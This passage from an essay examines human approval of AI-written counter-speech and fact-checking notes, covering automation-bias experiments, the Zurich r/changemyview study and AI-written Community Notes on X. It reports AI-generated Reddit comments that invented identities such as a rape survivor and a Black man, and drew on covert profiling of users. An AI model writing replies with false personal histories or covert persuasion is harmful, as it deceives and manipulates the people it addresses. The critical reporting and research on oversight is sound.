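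The team's descriptions of this result are hard to reconcile. The conference paper concludes that the professionals showed algorithm aversion and not automation bias, and an early summary by EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that they "largely ignored AI advice". There is some basis for this, because even when the AI clearly favoured one applicant, people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. But even a weak influence can change the overall result if it pushes everyone in the same direction. Reviewers who often overrule a machine and feel independent can therefore still pass on its slant.

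Gaudeul and colleagues held follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, who put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. This supports the earlier worry about FactFinderAI that an approver would mainly enforce the operator's values. A reviewer who notices a slant that the employer likes may not think it is their job to object.

Choosing between applicants is a different task from reading prose, and a bias is easier to see in a list of graded attributes than in a well-written paragraph. If professionals didn't resist a bias shown with plus and minus signs, reviewers probably won't do better with one hidden in the choice of facts. Changing the AI removed the gender bias but not the preference for one nationality over the other.

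### When the machine helps with the writing

The experiments on AI writing aids come closest to counter-speech, because people were replying to a social media post. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to answer a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their text. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue for one side.

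Sentences by people who had an assistant were about twice as likely to argue the assistant's side as sentences by people who wrote alone. Laziness explains part of this. On a scale from −1 to 1, the assistant moved the average position of people who finished in under 160 seconds by 0.38, compared with 0.20 for those who took four to six minutes. But participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and took 11.5% entirely from the assistant.

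Participants' opinions also shifted. In a survey after the task, 45% of those whose assistant had praised social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Few noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who shared the assistant's view and 30% of those who disagreed with it called its suggestions unbalanced.

A larger follow-up, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, found the same pattern in two experiments with 2,582 people, most of whom were unaware of the bias. If reading the suggestions is enough to change someone's mind, approvers could be affected too, since they read drafts all day and may write nothing.

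An approver's standards might then drift towards the machine's. In an earlier study, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, the psychologists Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute had people sort images of tissue samples with help from an AI that kept making the same obvious mistake. When the AI was gone, the participants went on making that mistake themselves. Sorting images is very different from judging political replies, and neither this study nor the writing experiments followed people through months of work. But an organisation that uses its reviewers' decisions to test for slant should occasionally compare them with the decisions of people who haven't been reading the drafts.

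### Remedies

A reviewer could decide what a good reply needs to say before opening the draft. Glickman and Sharot tested a version of this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. When the AI disagreed, they switched about a third of the time. Participants in both of Recchia and colleagues' experiments also answered first, but still moved strongly towards the AI's answer. Judging first therefore doesn't prevent deference. It may reduce it, but none of these experiments compared people who judged first with people who didn't. It does leave a record of the reviewer's initial view, so an organisation could see how often the draft changed that view and in which direction.

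**Planted errors.** An organisation can plant bad drafts in the queue to keep reviewers alert. In the nearest test, Beck and colleagues made the first three AI figures either all right or all wrong, and this made no meaningful difference to how people handled the remaining seven. But nobody told participants about the errors, and many may not have noticed them. Reviewers who are told straight away that they missed a planted error might respond differently. Vicente and Matute mention studies in which seeing an AI fail early did make people follow it less.

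Planted errors are useful even if they change nobody's behaviour, because they measure the detection rate. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted replies, their rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. But the planted errors have to resemble the real ones. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, a test that used only swapped digits would have given a detection rate of 82% and missed the 31% rate for errors of interpretation. The system must also block planted replies from publication, even when a reviewer approves them.

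Paying reviewers for accuracy has made little difference so far. Beck and colleagues offered £0.75 to the most accurate tenth of participants, which had no meaningful effect, though the prize was small and most people could expect not to win it. Recchia and colleagues paid the last 39 freelancers in their second experiment an extra $15 for each correct answer. Accuracy among those with only the AI's answer was 74% both before and after the change. Among those who also had the AI's list, it rose from 72% to 75%, but the instructions changed at the same time. Confidence in wrong answers still grew with research.

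None of these schemes paid reviewers specifically for catching errors. A scheme that did would have to penalize false rejections, since otherwise a reviewer could earn the maximum by rejecting everything.

The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to have the AI explain itself. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance, others in which they increased it, and a meta-analysis that found no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation and several rounds of practice.

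Showing reviewers arguments against the machine's answer looks more promising than showing them arguments for it. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, people who read an argument for each answer were more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, and the benefit was too small to clearly raise overall accuracy. For counter-speech, a second model could write the best objection to each draft and show it to the reviewer. Running the second model would cost little, but reviewers would have more to read, and a model with the same blind spots as the first would produce weak objections.

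**Warnings.** Vicente and Matute had 175 students diagnose an imaginary disease from tissue images with help from a biased AI. Telling students that the AI was wrong 20% of the time protected them better than telling them it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing. In a second experiment, a general warning about AI errors also reduced the bias that people picked up. In a third, people who had both the AI and the warning still made more errors than people who worked alone.

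In the follow-up experiments on writing, the researchers warned people before or after the task that the AI was biased, but "nothing helped", senior researcher Mor Naaman told Scientific American. The warning about discrimination didn't make the Joint Research Centre's professionals less likely to follow the biased AI either. Warnings may have helped the students because they could see from the image that the AI was wrong, whereas writers can't see on the page that an argument has swayed them. If so, a warning should help a reviewer check a date or a quotation but do little about slant.

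Reviewers may also think they need no warning. In *Human or machine?*, a 2026 study of people correcting translations, 93% of the 60 participants agreed that they check a text more carefully if they think AI wrote it. They were stating an intention, and planting errors in the texts would better test whether they follow it.

### When people do improve on the machine

Much of this evidence comes from people with little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that suited their expertise. Several of the nine used crowdsourcing workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. The studies that gave experts a realistic version of their own job found much weaker bias. The survey compares studies that differ in many other ways, so expertise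 may not be the whole explanation. Still, The Parliament Magazine describes a real case in child welfare in which specialists corrected an algorithm's erroneous advice.

Counter-speech experts also often reject or change AI drafts. Charity workers rejected more than half of GPT-2's unfiltered drafts, and Martone and colleagues' experts changed 60% of the drafts from a much better model. But GPT-2's faults were obvious, and changing a draft doesn't show that the reviewer found its most serious error. Nobody has published how many well-written but false replies these experts catch, which would be a better test.

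Expertise helps most when the reviewer knows something that the machine doesn't. Recchia and colleagues summarise an analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, but adding a person usually made the result worse when the AI was better.

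Recchia and colleagues found a similar explanation when they reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people using a chatbot had done better than either people or the chatbot alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one round of messages with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly. Those who did well may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest.

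This is a reason to match counter-speech drafts to reviewers who know the subject. Someone following the hostage releases that week would have caught FactFinderAI's false correction. A charity worker may know that a phrase in a reply offends the group the reply defends. Live access to news will reduce the first reviewer's advantage over models sooner than the second's, so an organisation needs to keep checking which errors its reviewers still catch.

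## Approved replies that still did harm or failed to help

Even a reviewer who knows the subject can approve a harmful reply if nobody has asked them to look for that kind of harm. In the best-documented example, University of Zurich researchers said they had read every AI-written comment before it appeared.

### The r/changemyview experiment

The comments appeared on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. This differs from ordinary counter-speech because the posts need not be hateful or false and the posters have asked for disagreement. But the comments went through the same approval step that many people want for counter-speech.

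*Can AI Change Your View* (2025), the researchers' draft paper, describes how they produced the comments between November 2024 and March 2025. Software randomly assigned each suitable post one of three kinds of reply. For generic replies, the language models saw only the post. For personalised replies, they also saw the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. For each reply, the software generated 16 drafts, and a judge model chose one in a knockout tournament. The winning draft usually went up about 15 minutes after the post. A researcher reviewed each comment to make sure nothing harmful or unethical was published.

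The team posted more than 1,700 comments, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. That is about 14 a day, so overwork probably doesn't explain what the reviewers let through. In one comment, a supposed survivor of statutory rape described what a 22-year-old woman did to him when he was 15. Another, written "as a Black man", dismissed Black Lives Matter as a product of algorithms and media companies, and invited readers to guess who owned those companies. Others were written as if by a domestic violence shelter worker, a trauma counsellor, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. A comment that mentioned an invented Hispanic wife won 12 deltas, according to a Mashable report copied by CCStartup.

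The comments worked very well by the researchers' measure. Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17%, and those from the specially trained model 9%, compared with 3% for replies by people. The comparison favours the AI somewhat, because the human figure covers every direct reply, including hasty ones, while each AI comment was the best of 16 drafts. The team also excluded more than half of the 1,061 posts it had answered because they were later deleted. Still, the personalised replies did better than 98% of the forum's most successful human debaters. The draft doesn't separate comments with invented biographies from the rest, so readers can't tell how much of the success came from the lies.

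### The defence and the complaints

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it was over. They admitted breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI and apologised, in a message the moderators quoted in a post preserved as AI Incident Database's *META* (2025). They argued that telling people would have made the study unfeasible, that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule, and that people on the forum ask to hear arguments against their views. Their defence also relied heavily on the manual review, which they called "substantial human oversight" and argued honoured the spirit of the rule against bots, according to Administrata's copy of a 404 Media story.

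The moderators replied that they would have refused permission. They objected that the researchers had profiled members and experimented on them without consent. They also said the university's ethics commission had authorised arguments based on values, and that the team had switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. They filed a complaint and asked the university to apologise, conduct an internal review, advise against publication and promise to get moderators' permission in future. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without posting anything to the forum itself.

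The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but at first defended publication, saying that the risks, including trauma, were minimal. It later emerged that before the study began, the university's ethics committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. A spokesperson said in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* that this advice wasn't legally binding. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the study "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reported that they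 apologised again and permanently stopped using the data.

Nobody measured the harm, so it is hard to say whether the university was right to call it "minimal". Casey Fiesler, an information scientist quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, thought the reaction on the forum was itself evidence of harm. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University worried that members would stop trusting that they were talking to people, which would make the forum much less useful. Members who accept that anonymous forums have always contained some invented life stories haven't thereby agreed to argue with a research team running 34 accounts, and a rape survivor who replied sympathetically to the team's invented survivor would have good reason to feel used.

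### What the reviewers checked

The researchers said they checked whether each comment was harmful or unethical. They have not published the rules they used or the number of drafts they rejected, so their detection rate is unknown. Their decisions suggest they looked mainly for abusive or dangerous text, and even by that standard some approvals are questionable. One approved comment accused members of a religious group of causing the deaths of hundreds of innocent people.

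In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, programmer Simon Willison questioned how a review for unethical content could pass the invented biographies. The reviewers can hardly have missed the claim in a comment that opens by describing its author as a survivor. More likely, they saw it and did not count it as harm. Of the five things a reviewer might mean by "safe", they seem to have checked whether the comment was civil. They don't seem to have rejected comments for being untrue or for being dishonest about who was speaking. They also knew that every comment broke the rules of the forum where it appeared.

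Better instructions would have solved part of the problem. A rule against claiming any personal history or identity is easy to apply, because reviewers can see the claim in the reply, and a language model could flag most cases automatically. The rule would have stopped the replies that claimed to come from a survivor, a counsellor and a Black opponent of Black Lives Matter.

Every comment broke the forum's rule on undisclosed AI, regardless of its wording. The personalised comments also relied on profiles of users who didn't know they were being profiled. The researchers falsely told the profiling model that these users had given informed consent. None of this is visible in a finished comment, so an outside reviewer would have had to ask how the software produced it. A reviewer who took the forum's rules seriously would have had to reject all 1,700 comments, which would have ended the experiment.

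The reviewers were members of the Zurich team and wanted the experiment to go ahead. The ethics committee had already given them the most important instruction, which was to follow the platform's rules. The study lacked a reviewer who had no stake in it and had the power to stop it. Reddit's own enforcement came closer to that, having already removed 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person or a program*, a critique from the University of Melbourne. A charity or ministry that has its own campaign staff approve replies would have the same weakness.

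### Replies that people approved and haters ignored

The Zurich reviewers could have found most of the problems by asking more questions. But no reviewer can tell from a draft whether the reply will make a hateful person less hateful, because that depends on how people react. Finding out requires experiments in which some people get replies and others don't.

The 2021 Twitter experiment by Hangartner, Donnay and colleagues is a useful baseline because people wrote the replies. The researchers assigned 1,350 users who had posted xenophobic or racist messages to receive an empathetic reply, a warning about consequences, a humorous reply or no reply. Only empathy had consistent effects. It increased deletions of the original messages by 0.2 standard deviations, or about five percentage points if about 7% of users would have deleted their message anyway, and it reduced new xenophobic messages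 over the next four weeks by 0.1 standard deviations. A follow-up, *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups reduces hate speech* (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025), tested four strategies on the senders of 2,102 xenophobic messages and found that asking them to take a minority's perspective reduced both hate speech and its spread.

Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, tested whether replies work better when a language model tailors them to each post. In June and July 2024, they searched X for hateful posts and randomly assigned the people who wrote them to five groups. One group got no reply. Two got standard messages written by people, one group receiving an appeal to empathy and the other a warning of consequences. The remaining two got the same types of message, but written by Meta's Llama 3 for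 each post. The researchers followed the 2,664 users in the analysis for two weeks.

This is a good test of approval because the replies had passed more checks than most. The researchers manually ensured that each one had an appropriate tone, avoided bias and was culturally sensitive. They had also surveyed 500 people, who were equally likely to recognise the model's warnings and human-written ones as warnings.

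| Reply | Users who deleted the post | Hateful posts in the next two weeks | Change in toxicity of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Standard empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| Tailored empathy (AI) | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| Standard warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| Tailored warning (AI) | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

Bär and colleagues found that the standard warning, which they picked at random for each user from five ready-made versions, did best. It reduced hateful posts by about one per person compared with no reply, after adjusting for differences between users. The tailored warning led to 0.84 more hateful posts than the standard one, and tailored empathy raised toxicity by 2.8 percentage points more than standard empathy did.

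The word "backfire" in the title could mislead, because both of those results compare the model's replies with standard replies rather than with no reply. Compared with no reply, the only statistically significant harm was that people who got tailored empathy were less likely to delete their post. If the five groups were equal in size, that is about 20 deletions, against about 38 with no reply. Standard empathy had nearly the same effect, so the cause may be empathy rather than AI. Tailored empathy was also followed by fewer hateful posts than no reply, though that difference could be due to chance.

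The main analysis made 18 comparisons, so about one would look significant by chance even if the replies had no effect. Four looked significant, but none would pass the strictest common correction for multiple tests, which divides the 5% threshold by 18. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that carefully approved replies brought little benefit, and weaker evidence that they made people worse.

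The study also can't show why the tailored replies did worse than the standard ones. The model wrote all the tailored replies and people wrote all the standard ones, so the effect of tailoring can't be separated from the effect of AI authorship. Bär and colleagues suggest that users may have recognised the replies as AI-written and resented getting empathy from a machine, but they didn't ask the users.

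Some of the replies were also odd in ways that a check on tone would miss. One politely warned someone who had called the investor Bill Ackman a parasite of "potential legal repercussions". Another lectured a user who had called Joe Biden a Nazi about the feelings of people who suffered under the real Nazis. A stricter reviewer might have decided that neither post needed an answer. Llama 3 is now an old model. The researchers saw no difference in quality when they tried GPT-4, but newer models may write replies that sound less like a lecture.

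Empathetic replies increased deletions in the 2021 Twitter experiment but appeared to reduce them in the 2024 one, even though the standard messages of 2024 drew on those of 2021. Bär and colleagues think the platform, which had become X in the meantime, may have grown more hostile. A reviewer in 2024 who followed the best published evidence would have approved the empathetic replies and been wrong about their effect.

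### Replies that look persuasive

People often judge counter-speech by asking readers how good it looks, which is also roughly what an approver does. Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) did this with about 4,800 raters in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*. They built 36 versions of a reply-writing system on Llama 2, a model from 2023. Some versions received only the toxic message. Others also received earlier messages in the conversation, ten previous posts by the same user, or a summary of the user's style and interests. Some had extra training on counter-speech or on Reddit's political forums.

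*Contextualized Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the work, used automatic scores to pick six versions for human rating, because testing every version on people would have taken too long. Some of the six had the best scores and some the worst, and all were compared with the basic model. Raters scored 20 typical replies from each on relevance, adequacy, truthfulness, how artificial they seemed, and how persuasive they were. For persuasiveness, the raters guessed whether a reply would bring the toxic user back to a civil conversation and whether it would make the whole discussion more civil. The automatic scores predicted the human scores poorly.

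Adding the conversation and the user's history improved the ratings for adequacy and persuasiveness, but several other kinds of tailoring made the replies look worse than the basic model's. An organisation choosing between systems could learn from this that more context isn't always better.

But the raters were predicting how other people would behave. None of them had written the toxic messages, and nobody sent the replies to the people who had. Cima and colleagues found that some tailored replies look more persuasive, while Bär and colleagues found that tailored replies did no better, and sometimes worse, at changing behaviour. The studies used different models, platforms and kinds of tailoring, so their results don't contradict each other, but they do mean that a high rating can't stand in for a measured effect. Nobody seems to have rated a set of counter-speech replies and then posted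 the same ones to test whether the ratings predict their effect.

Using typical replies also leaves out the unusual ones, which an approver most needs to catch. The best-rated approach used the recipient's posting history, as the Zurich team's personalised replies did. A rater sees a reply that fits the conversation well, but the recipient may wonder why a stranger has been reading their old posts.

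### What onlookers do

A reply that doesn't change the hateful poster's mind may still influence onlookers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Echoes of Norms* with a chatbot called Civilbot. They recruited people who opposed hate speech but usually stayed silent in public discussions. Each participant chose eight topics. For each topic, they read a hateful post and a reply from Civilbot, and answered questions about their attitudes before and after.

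Each of Civilbot's eight reply styles used a question or a statement, a friendly or critical tone, and an appeal to reason or emotion. Appeals to reason usually did better, particularly with a friendly tone. Participants generally found the bot credible and took its replies as a sign of what the community considered acceptable, but thought its reasoning was too shallow to be very persuasive.

The replies had small effects on participants' willingness to speak up, in both directions. A good reply encouraged some people to join in, while others felt that the bot had answered for them. A poor reply put some people off, but led others to step in because the bot was doing so badly. A reviewer can't tell from the draft which will happen. A good reply might even reduce the total amount of counter-speech if several people who would have written something decide they no longer need to. That could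 be good if it spares them abuse, or bad if the victim would rather have heard from neighbours than from a bot.

Wang and colleagues measured participants' confidence and willingness and interviewed them, but did not count what they later posted. Bär and colleagues warn about this gap between intention and behaviour, and it is likely to be wide among people who usually stay silent. Wang's participants already opposed hate speech, so the study can't show whether a bot would influence undecided onlookers. Obermaier, Buerger and Frischlich argue more broadly in *The role of AI in Counterspeech* that the risks of automated counter-speech come from social dynamics as well as from the text.

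### Testing before deployment

An organisation could run its own trial before using a system widely. It would select posts that qualify for a reply and randomly assign the people who wrote them to receive no reply, a standard human-written message, or an approved AI-written reply. The standard message is worth including because it did better than the model's replies in the 2024 experiment and needs approval only once.

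The number of people needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold, is approximately

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of people who delete their posts in the two groups. To detect a fall from 7.1% to 3.7%, as in the 2024 experiment, a trial needs roughly 700 people per group. Bär and colleagues had about 530. Detecting a change from 7% to 6% takes about 9,500.

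An account that found 300 suitable posts a day, all by different people, and divided them equally among the three groups could reach 700 per group in a week and 9,500 in about three months. A large operator can therefore run a serious trial, but a small charity could detect only big effects and would do better to share a trial with others.

A trial also needs to measure the right outcomes. The Zurich team counted deltas, and on that measure its experiment succeeded. For counter-speech, deletions and later hateful posts are a reasonable start, but the organisation should also ask the people under attack whether the reply helped them. It should record whether onlookers joined in, which side they took, and whether the forum's moderators complained. Someone outside the project should decide beforehand what result would stop it.

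Trials can themselves do harm. Bär and colleagues had approval from their university's ethics board, told users about the study afterwards and let them withdraw, which 15 did. But they treated acceptance of X's terms of service as consent to receive the replies. They also made their accounts look like natural users by giving them ordinary English names and filling them with innocuous posts, such as one about a sunset. These accounts also misled people about who was speaking, though they didn't claim to be rape survivors.

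The Zurich researchers argued that disclosure would have ruined their study. That may be true of research into whether AI text persuades people who believe a human wrote it, but it is a poor excuse for an organisation that intends to label its replies, because it needs to test labelled replies. Such an organisation can ask the forum's moderators first and publish its plan. The trial will also show whether the replies work only when readers think a person wrote them.

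Approval would still be necessary, because a trial measures averages and can miss rare disasters. If one reply in 1,000 is as bad as FactFinderAI's denial of a family's murder, a trial of 500 replies has a 61% chance of including no such reply. A reviewer at least has a chance of stopping one.

Trial results also go out of date, as the reversal on empathy between 2021 and 2024 suggests. If the model or the platform's users change, replies that once helped could become useless or harmful while reviewers go on approving them by the same rules. To detect this, an organisation could leave a small random share of suitable posts unanswered after launch and keep comparing how those posters behave with how posters who receive replies behave. It should exempt threats and other urgent cases, where withholding help from a victim would be hard to defend.

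## AI-written Community Notes and approval by raters who disagree

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, relies on approval from people who often disagree, whereas the Zurich reviewers all wanted the same experiment to go ahead. Volunteers write short corrections with sources, other volunteers rate them, and X displays a note beneath a post only if raters with opposing views find it helpful.

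In July 2025 X began letting developers connect AI writers to Community Notes, and AI-written notes have appeared in its public data since September. AI writers must earn the right to submit notes and can lose it, according to BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts*. Only people's ratings determine which notes X displays. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, Purnell's (2026) evaluation for the think tank R Street, reports 93 AI notes in September 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026. Because X releases its notes and ratings, outsiders can study human approval here far more closely than in any of the earlier cases.

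### The bridging calculation

Raters mark a note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X doesn't simply average these ratings, because the larger political camp would then win every dispute. It uses bridging, a scoring rule that favours text approved by people who usually disagree with one another. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, a paper by academics and X staff, give the core formula. It predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as

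*r*ᵤₙ = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ.

Here μ is how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and *i*ᵤ is how generous this rater is. The product *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ measures how well the note suits the rater's viewpoint, so it is positive for a match and negative for a clash. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's appeal after allowing for viewpoint, and X uses it as the helpfulness score. The software estimates all these values from past ratings. It has no data on which raters are left-wing or right-wing, but in practice the viewpoint number correlates closely with politics.

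Suppose 80 left-leaning raters (*f*ᵤ = −1) and 20 right-leaning raters (*f*ᵤ = +1) judge two notes. Assume that μ is 0.3, all raters are equally generous, and a note needs a score of 0.4 to appear.

| | Left-leaning raters who approve | Right-leaning raters who approve | All raters who approve | Helpfulness score | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0.20 | No |
| Note B | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.45 | Yes |

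For note A, the left's ratings require 0.3 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = 1, and the right's require 0.3 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 0. Adding the two equations gives *i*ₙ = 0.2, so *f*ₙ = −0.5. The formula attributes most of note A's popularity to its politics. For note B, *f*ₙ is 0 and *i*ₙ is 0.45. Note B appears, even though note A would win a simple vote.

In this simplified version, the score is the average of the two sides' approval rates minus μ. A note that nobody on the right approves of cannot score above 0.2, even if every rater on the left approves of it. The real system is stricter because it pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero and, according to Purnell, uses a filter to hold back notes whose early ratings split sharply along political lines.

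### An AI writer on the live platform

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. When users flagged a post as possibly misleading, Grok searched the web and X for evidence, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decided whether to write a note. The system wrote no note for about 36% of posts, mostly because people were unlikely to see them as misleading. The drafts went through automatic checks on links, length and opinionated wording, and then went straight to the raters.

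The system submitted 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, and 42,521 raters gave the two sets 108,169 ratings. X labels AI notes, so the raters could tell which notes were AI-written. The table shows, for each group of raters, the average share of a note's ratings that were "helpful" or "not helpful".

| Raters' viewpoint | AI notes: helpful | Human notes: helpful | AI notes: not helpful | Human notes: not helpful |
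|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% | 18.0% | 28.7% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 7.6% | 18.4% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% | 23.7% | 28.6% |

Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all preferred the AI notes, but the advantage was about half as large among right-leaning raters as in the other two groups. In a statistical model that accounts for differences between individual notes and raters, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher on the 0-to-1 rating scale among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones.

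Li and Bakker's main model treats viewpoint as a number, *x*, which is negative on the left and positive on the right. It puts the AI advantage at

0.104 − 0.087*x* − 0.190*x*².

AI notes' advantage is largest near the centre and shrinks towards both extremes, faster on the right. It reaches zero at about *x* = 0.55 on the right and *x* = −1 on the left, and beyond those points the model predicts that raters prefer human notes. The exact crossing points depend on the shape of curve the researchers chose, but their statement that AI notes did better "across the political spectrum" still fits the three broad groups better than the far right. This difference matters more for a bridging score than for an ordinary vote, because a bridging score depends heavily on the less convinced side.

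Despite the better ratings, X published only 13.07% of the AI notes, compared with 18.02% of the human ones. Timing probably explains much of the difference. People could write a note as soon as they saw a post, while the AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The human notes had more time to collect ratings and received a median of 51, compared with 22 for the AI notes. The algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings.

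Li and Bakker found that, among notes with at least 30 ratings, X published 27.9% of the AI notes and 27.0% of the human ones. When they compared notes written within an hour of each other, the rates were 21.6% and 22.8%, though only 405 notes qualified. They also recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes then averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18, a statistically significant difference, but there was no clear difference in how many would have been published.

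People who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them equal marks 71% of the time. They preferred the AI note in 15.8% of comparisons and the human note in 13.2%. So raters appear to accept this system's notes about as readily as human ones. The experiment doesn't support the stronger claim that AI notes are more likely to be published.

### Why R Street found a larger advantage

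Purnell's evaluation seems to support that stronger claim. It covers 31,464 notes by 24 AI writers and 392,451 notes by people, from September 2025 to March 2026. X published 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human notes.

But this comparison covers every note, and people write about many posts that AI writers mostly skip, such as cryptocurrency scams. On the posts in Li and Bakker's experiment, X published 18.02% of the human notes, almost exactly the rate Purnell found for AI notes. Much of AI's advantage in the R Street figures may therefore come from which posts AI writers answer.

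Purnell also calculates a success rate among notes that reached a final verdict, which was 88.8% for AI and 68.5% for people. This rate reasonably excludes notes that too few people rated. But it also excludes the most divisive notes, which the polarisation filter held back, so it can't show how well AI writes for a divided audience. By Purnell's figures, the filter held back roughly 15,500 AI notes, almost half of all AI submissions. If those count as failures, the AI success rate drops to about 26%. The human rate would fall too, but Purnell gives no matching breakdown for human notes, so the size of the drop is unknown.

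In both studies, raters who disliked an AI note often said the post hadn't needed one. Purnell gives the example of a note that correctly stated where a meme character came from but didn't account for the post being a joke. Li and Bakker's system made similar mistakes with satire and personal opinion, even though it included a step to avoid them. The raters were useful here because a filter that checked only facts and tone would have approved these notes.

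### Revising a draft through raters' feedback

Raters can't change the text of ordinary Community Notes. In February 2026 X added Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note and can rewrite it in response to ratings and written suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 19,146 versions of these notes, on 10,600 posts.

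The final versions scored higher for helpfulness than the first drafts, and notes with more revisions improved more. Feedback probably caused some of the improvement, but there was no comparison group whose drafts Grok revised without suggestions. The raters also changed, since only about 41% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second.

X published 1.8% of collaborative notes, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone. The median collaborative note received ratings from five people, and a note needs at least five ratings to be scored. The collaborative notes may also have been for posts that were harder to write notes on, since about three-quarters of those posts had no other note. The low rate therefore doesn't show that editing made the notes worse.

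The suggestions that changed the text were mostly about evidence and wording. Revised notes included 38% of the suggestions that criticised a source and 31% of the editorial ones, but only 1.2% of those that expressed a moral or personal judgement. Some of those judgements were presumably rants about the post, which a fact-checking note should ignore. But a rater who thought a note was accurate but unfair would have had little chance of getting it rewritten for being unfair, though they could still rate it unhelpful.

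The people who gave feedback had longer histories on the system, had rated far more notes and held more polarised views than the raters of ordinary notes. When a revision drew on suggestions from people at the political extremes, the helpfulness score rose less. Asking for written comments seems to attract the most committed people, who aren't necessarily the best judges of what other people will accept.

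### Who runs the AI writers

By May 2026 eight AI accounts were writing about half of the notes on X, according to Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. In November 2025 Indicator had found that one AI account was already the top contributor, with 1,143 notes, 174 of them rated helpful. Mahadevan reports in *How this bot compares to other AI Community Notes writers* that most of the eight run on Grok, which can read X's data in ways that other models can't.

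Accounts conflict over who runs the most productive AI writers. Purnell wrote that the operators were unknown, but R Street, announcing the study, attributed these writers to "small-scale operators". In October 2026 Renée DiResta, a researcher who studies election rumours, reported that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the system. Her finding is later and more specific, and X does have a writer of its own. *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the software, which X has released for anyone to use.

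If DiResta is right, X chooses many of the posts that get a draft, writes the draft, sets the scoring rules and publishes the result. The raters would then be the only independent part of the process. They can judge only the notes they are shown, so they can't correct a slant in the choice of posts. Purnell also warns that a few operators could introduce a consistent bias.

X's rules also affect which subjects get attention. Miller and colleagues describe a quota that depends on how often a writer's notes succeed. A writer that focuses on partisan rumours will have more notes fail, so it will be allowed to submit fewer.

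### One approver, then a crowd

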